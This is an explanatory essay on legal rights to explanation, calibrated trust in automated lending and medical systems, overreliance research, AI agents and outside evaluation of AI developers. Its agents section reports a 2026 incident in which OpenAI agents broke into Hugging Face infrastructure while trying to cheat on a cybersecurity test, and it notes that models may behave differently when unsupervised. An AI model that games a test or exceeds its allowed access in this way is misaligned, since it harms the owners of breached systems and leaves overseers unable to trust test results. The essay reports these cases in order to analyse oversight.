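European law has more of a double standard for private lenders than for public officials. The CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions, so a bank doesn't owe the same explanation if a loan officer decides without an automated system. Public officials have wider duties. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions, whether or not it uses software. In England, section 5 of the Bail Act 1976 requires courts to give reasons for refusing bail or imposing conditions,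 so that the defendant can consider applying to another court.

Courts seldom check whether such reasons really led to the decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he reached a decision, and compared him to a judge, who wouldn't have to answer such questions either. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the same court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it. American courts hearing discrimination cases also regularly ask whether an employer's stated reason is a pretext.

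### Stakes, audiences and causes

These laws take only rough account of the stakes. The GDPR has a single threshold, so someone refused a mortgage has the same right to an explanation as the Austrian customer, who won her original case over a phone contract worth €10 a month. The AI Act mostly classifies systems by their use. Under Regulation B, the lender's duty doesn't depend on the size of the loan. A business with more than $1 million in annual revenue must make a written request for the reasons, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give them orally. These exceptions depend more on who is asking and how much work the lender can manage than on how much harm a wrong refusal would do.

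Simple thresholds let people get an explanation without having to argue about how much a particular refusal matters. But they also mean that the law rarely requires a better explanation when more is at stake.

EU law distinguishes between audiences better than US law does. The applicant gets a short account in plain language, a court can see the formula, and under the AI Act the bank will get instructions for using the system. The American notice is written only for the applicant, and it may not contain everything she needs.

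The law also tends to require different kinds of explanation for decisions made by machines and by people. The rights to an explanation in the GDPR and Regulation B require companies to say what actually went into an automated refusal, but not to show that those factors were good ones. An American lender could give the carpenter "length of employment" as the reason, which would be the true cause of the refusal but a poor justification. When officials decide, the law usually requires reasons that would justify the decision, and presumes that they are the real ones. A magistrate who is harsher on untidy defendants can meet this requirement by citing a defendant's lack of a permanent address.

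## How does trust change the amount of explanation needed?

Trusting a system can mean giving it authority or having confidence in it. A bank gives its lending model authority by letting it decide loans without anyone checking, and has confidence in the model when it has good reason to think the decisions are right. The bank needs more assurance as it gives the model more authority, because the model can do more damage before someone notices. A better record makes any one decision less likely to be wrong, so the bank has less need for an explanation of each one.

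These effects oppose each other, because a bank will usually give a model more authority as its record improves. Suppose the model makes no serious mistakes on 1,000 small loans. As a rule of thumb, if a system has no failures in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 0.3%. If each serious mistake loses an entire £500 loan, mistakes cost the bank at most about £1.50 per loan, and it would hardly be worth paying someone to read an explanation of each decision.

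Suppose the bank is pleased with the model and lets it approve £500,000 mortgages. The same failure rate could cost the bank £1,500 per mortgage. To bring that back down to £1.50, the bank would need to see the model decide a million mortgages without a failure, and its record on small loans wouldn't count. No bank could wait for that, so it needs other evidence, such as a close look at how the model works or an explanation that an officer can check before the bank lends the money.

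Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance on language models as relying on them "beyond their warranted capabilities". People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Since a model can be reliable on some cases and not others, an officer with calibrated trust might follow the bank's model on salaried applicants but check its advice about the self-employed.

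### Can testing replace explanation?

Medicine provides good examples of trusting something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than those who took a placebo. A doctor who insisted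 on a convincing mechanism might have rejected aspirin and kept performing radical mastectomies.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a general theory along these lines, which they call computational reliabilism. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor is justified in believing its results if it is a reliable process, meaning one that gets most results right, even if nobody can follow its calculations. A run of lucky results wouldn't be enough. They describe four kinds of evidence for reliability:

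- Developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and experimental data.
- The results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- The program has a record of success in use.
- Experts in the field have assessed it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations provide a firmer basis for trust. If a second program explains dose-AI's results, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to accepting such explanations without checking them, but it doesn't apply to the bank's scorecard, because an officer can add up the points himself. By Durán and Jongsma's own theory, a doctor could also trust an opaque explanatory program if tests showed it was reliable. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as one more kind of evidence.

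Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors might both accept the prediction, but one might give antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma think doctors need to be able to explain what the possible treatments involve, rather than how the algorithm works.

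### What a good record can miss

The argument from medicine works only if a system is tested under the conditions in which it will be used. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight given to asthma.

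Someone who favours testing could reply that the network was right about who would die under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care, a use nobody had tested. But a hospital might not realise that these are different tasks. If it only compared the predictions with its records of deaths, it would find them accurate and might then start sending people with asthma home.

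Conditions can also change after an algorithm has been tested. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. It learns that severe cancer is more common in a postcode with a toxic factory, and uses this when a scan is unclear. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate how serious cancer is in people who live there. The error is hard to spot, because a patient who has an unnecessary operation doesn't find out that her tumour would never have harmed her. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. But an explanation that mentioned the postcode could alert a local doctor who knew the factory had closed.

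They add that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that their theory allows for degrees of trust and further kinds of evidence. They also say that doctors should at least understand the data that go into a system and be able to judge whether its output is reasonable. This narrows the disagreement, since a doctor may not be able to judge a surprising diagnosis without knowing which data it depends on.

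Testing can also miss rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, but a bank that uses it on 100,000 applications should expect about ten failures. Someone who can read the model may find such a flaw before it causes harm. For example, anyone who read the bank's application form carefully could have predicted, before the self-employed carpenter applied, that the bank would refuse him.

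Finally, a model's good record under supervision may not continue without it. Suppose the model gives bad advice on 5% of applications and officers catch four-fifths of these mistakes, so the bank's customers see an error rate of 1%. If managers treat this as the model's own error rate and remove the officers, the rate will rise to 5%. They can avoid this by recording the model's advice before an officer sees it.

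That solution depends on the model giving the same advice whether or not anyone is supervising it, which is harder to establish for a system that acts in many different settings. A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the settings tested.

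### When a user follows good and bad advice

Even a reliable system is useful only if people respond well to its advice. Véliz and colleagues worry about automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable automated systems are, and suggest that transparency might protect against it. To see what an explanation would have to do, suppose a model advises a loan officer to approve or refuse each application, and its advice is right 80% of the time. The officer accepts 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. When he rejects the advice, he does the opposite, which is correct only if the advice was wrong.

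If r is the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice he accepts and w the share of wrong advice he accepts, then

share of correct decisions = ra + (1 − r)(1 − w)

Without explanations, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The table compares this with the result if explanations make him more willing to accept advice.

| For every 100 applications | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
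| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 |
| Explanation raises both rates by 5 points | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 81 |
| Explanation raises only the first rate by 5 points | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |
| Officer accepts all advice | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

Without explanations, the officer accepts 86% of the advice from a model that is right 80% of the time. His trust looks fairly well calibrated overall, but he so rarely rejects the model's incorrect advice that the bank would make better decisions by always following it.

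An explanation that raises both rates helps him make more correct decisions, but only because he follows a good adviser more often. The gap between the two rates is still 20 points. A researcher who measured only the number of correct decisions could easily mistake this for better judgment, because he makes just one fewer correct decision than he would if the explanation had raised only the first rate.

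The difference matters more when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose accepting wrong advice costs the bank ten times as much as rejecting right advice. If each rejection of right advice costs one unit, the total cost without explanations is 8 + 140 = 148. It rises to 154 if explanations make people accept more of both right and wrong advice, but falls to 144 if they make people accept only more right advice.

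It also matters in cases the model handles badly. If the model is right about only 40% of self-employed applicants, the officer decides 54 of 100 such cases correctly without explanations, 53 if explanations raise both rates, and 56 if they raise only the first. So an explanation that merely persuades can improve overall results while making decisions worse in the cases where people most need to catch the model's mistakes.

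### Do explanations help people spot bad advice?

Early experiments were mostly discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice on three sets of tasks from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

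Letting people see how a model works can also backfire. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) asked participants to estimate the prices of flats, and varied how many features a model used and whether they could see its internal workings. Participants found it easier to predict the output of a clear model with few features. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a clear model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

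*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests a reason for these results. People weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves or just accepting the answer. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation was often about as much work as doing the task. The researchers had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI, and varied how hard the mazes were to solve and how hard the explanations were to check. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but the explanation was easy to check. For example, checking whether a highlighted path runs into a wall is much easier than finding the way out.

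The loan officer can easily check "the model recorded zero months in his current job" against a carpenter's tax returns. Checking "his profile resembles those of borrowers who defaulted" takes more work, because the officer would have to find those borrowers and work out what they had in common.

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises several experiments in which such explanations made people rely more on the models, while statements of uncertainty made them rely less. People responded more to the consistency of a model's answers than to their correctness. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model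 gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

These findings fit the idea that people use explanations well when the explanations are easy to check. A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, and can look up a cited source. But a false explanation can still be consistent. Statements of uncertainty have a similar limit, because they help people tell good answers from bad ones only if the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong. If it hedges everything equally, people will also accept less of its good advice.

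Researchers can measure overreliance directly only if they know which answers are wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers during three tasks, then examined how much the errors influenced people's finished work. This is close to measuring the officer's 70%. Overreliance is harder to measure outside the laboratory, where many answers are partly right or a matter of opinion.

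### What the meta-analyses show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better. The officer in the example is in the second situation. If he would be right 70% of the time by himself, the model's advice raises this to 78%, but the model alone would be right 80% of the time.

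Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of experiments with generative AI, such as language models. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

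The new analysis is more favorable to explanations. People gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). This doesn't show that explanations calibrate trust, because people would also gain if explanations persuaded them to follow an AI that was better than they were, as in the second row of the table. It would be more informative to know whether explanations helped the person and AI together beat the better of the two working alone, but the paper reports no similar link there.

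Experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers made only small checks of this work. A better test would randomly assign people to get an explanation or not, and report separately how often they accepted right and wrong advice.

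A different way to reduce overreliance is to make people think about the evidence for themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from helping people understand how reliable the AI is. For example, a bank could have its officers record their own decision before seeing the model's. That would take longer, so it makes more sense for mortgages than for small loans.

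### AI agents with long tasks

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. The two kinds of trust differ sharply here because people often give agents more authority so that they don't have to follow every step.

Suppose a bank's agent handles a mortgage application in 100 steps, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If each step is right 99% of the time, the agent will complete the application correctly only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. This calculation is too pessimistic for some tasks, because real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. Still, it shows why a good record on short questions is weak evidence about long tasks. The bank needs a record on tasks of similar length, where the agent had similar freedom to act.

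Asking the agent to explain all 100 steps wouldn't help much. A manager who checked every explanation might take as long as someone doing the work, and one who skimmed them might just become more confident. The manager would do better to ask for explanations before steps where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as transferring money, sending personal data outside the bank or doing something nobody asked for. The agent could then show the document it relied on, which a manager can check quickly. The bank should also keep its own log of what the agent did, because a language model's account of its reasoning may leave out what influenced it.

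This concern proved real in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure was more than 100 times lower when they ran with the public ChatGPT setup. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that a good record there would have been little help in predicting what the agents would do in the test.

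### Evidence from outside the company

A bank that buys a model can test it on loan applications, but it can't see how the developer trained it or what went wrong in the developer's own tests. It can take the developer's word or rely on someone independent who has looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that external evaluators can help confirm that a developer's internal tests effectively measure a model's abilities and risks.

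In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about how to use them, and talk to staff. The consulting firm Accenture is the first partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says the evaluators will make its accountability "more verifiable" rather than reduce it. OpenAI has made a similar commitment and said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

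These evaluators could provide both kinds of evidence discussed above by testing a model and by investigating why it behaved as it did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes to investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Investigators can do all of this without having to believe the model's own explanation.

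But the public then has to decide how far to trust the evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators can see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. An accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September also promises outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

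Evaluators also depend on staff being willing to talk to them. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff may say less to evaluators if they fear losing their jobs.

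Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier called for binding rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his proposal would require qualified outsiders to test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and would let a government agency block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The comparison is with aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they fly. Passengers don't need to understand a plane's software, but they rely on inspectors who can examine the design and ground the plane.

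Readers also need to calibrate their trust in what evaluators publish. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, focused on whether the model could speed up AI research. METR said its summary didn't assess whether the model follows its intended goals and limits. It also disclosed that Anthropic could review the summary and suggest edits, though METR approved the final text. A bank that read the assessment as general approval of the model would be relying on it for something METR hadn't checked.
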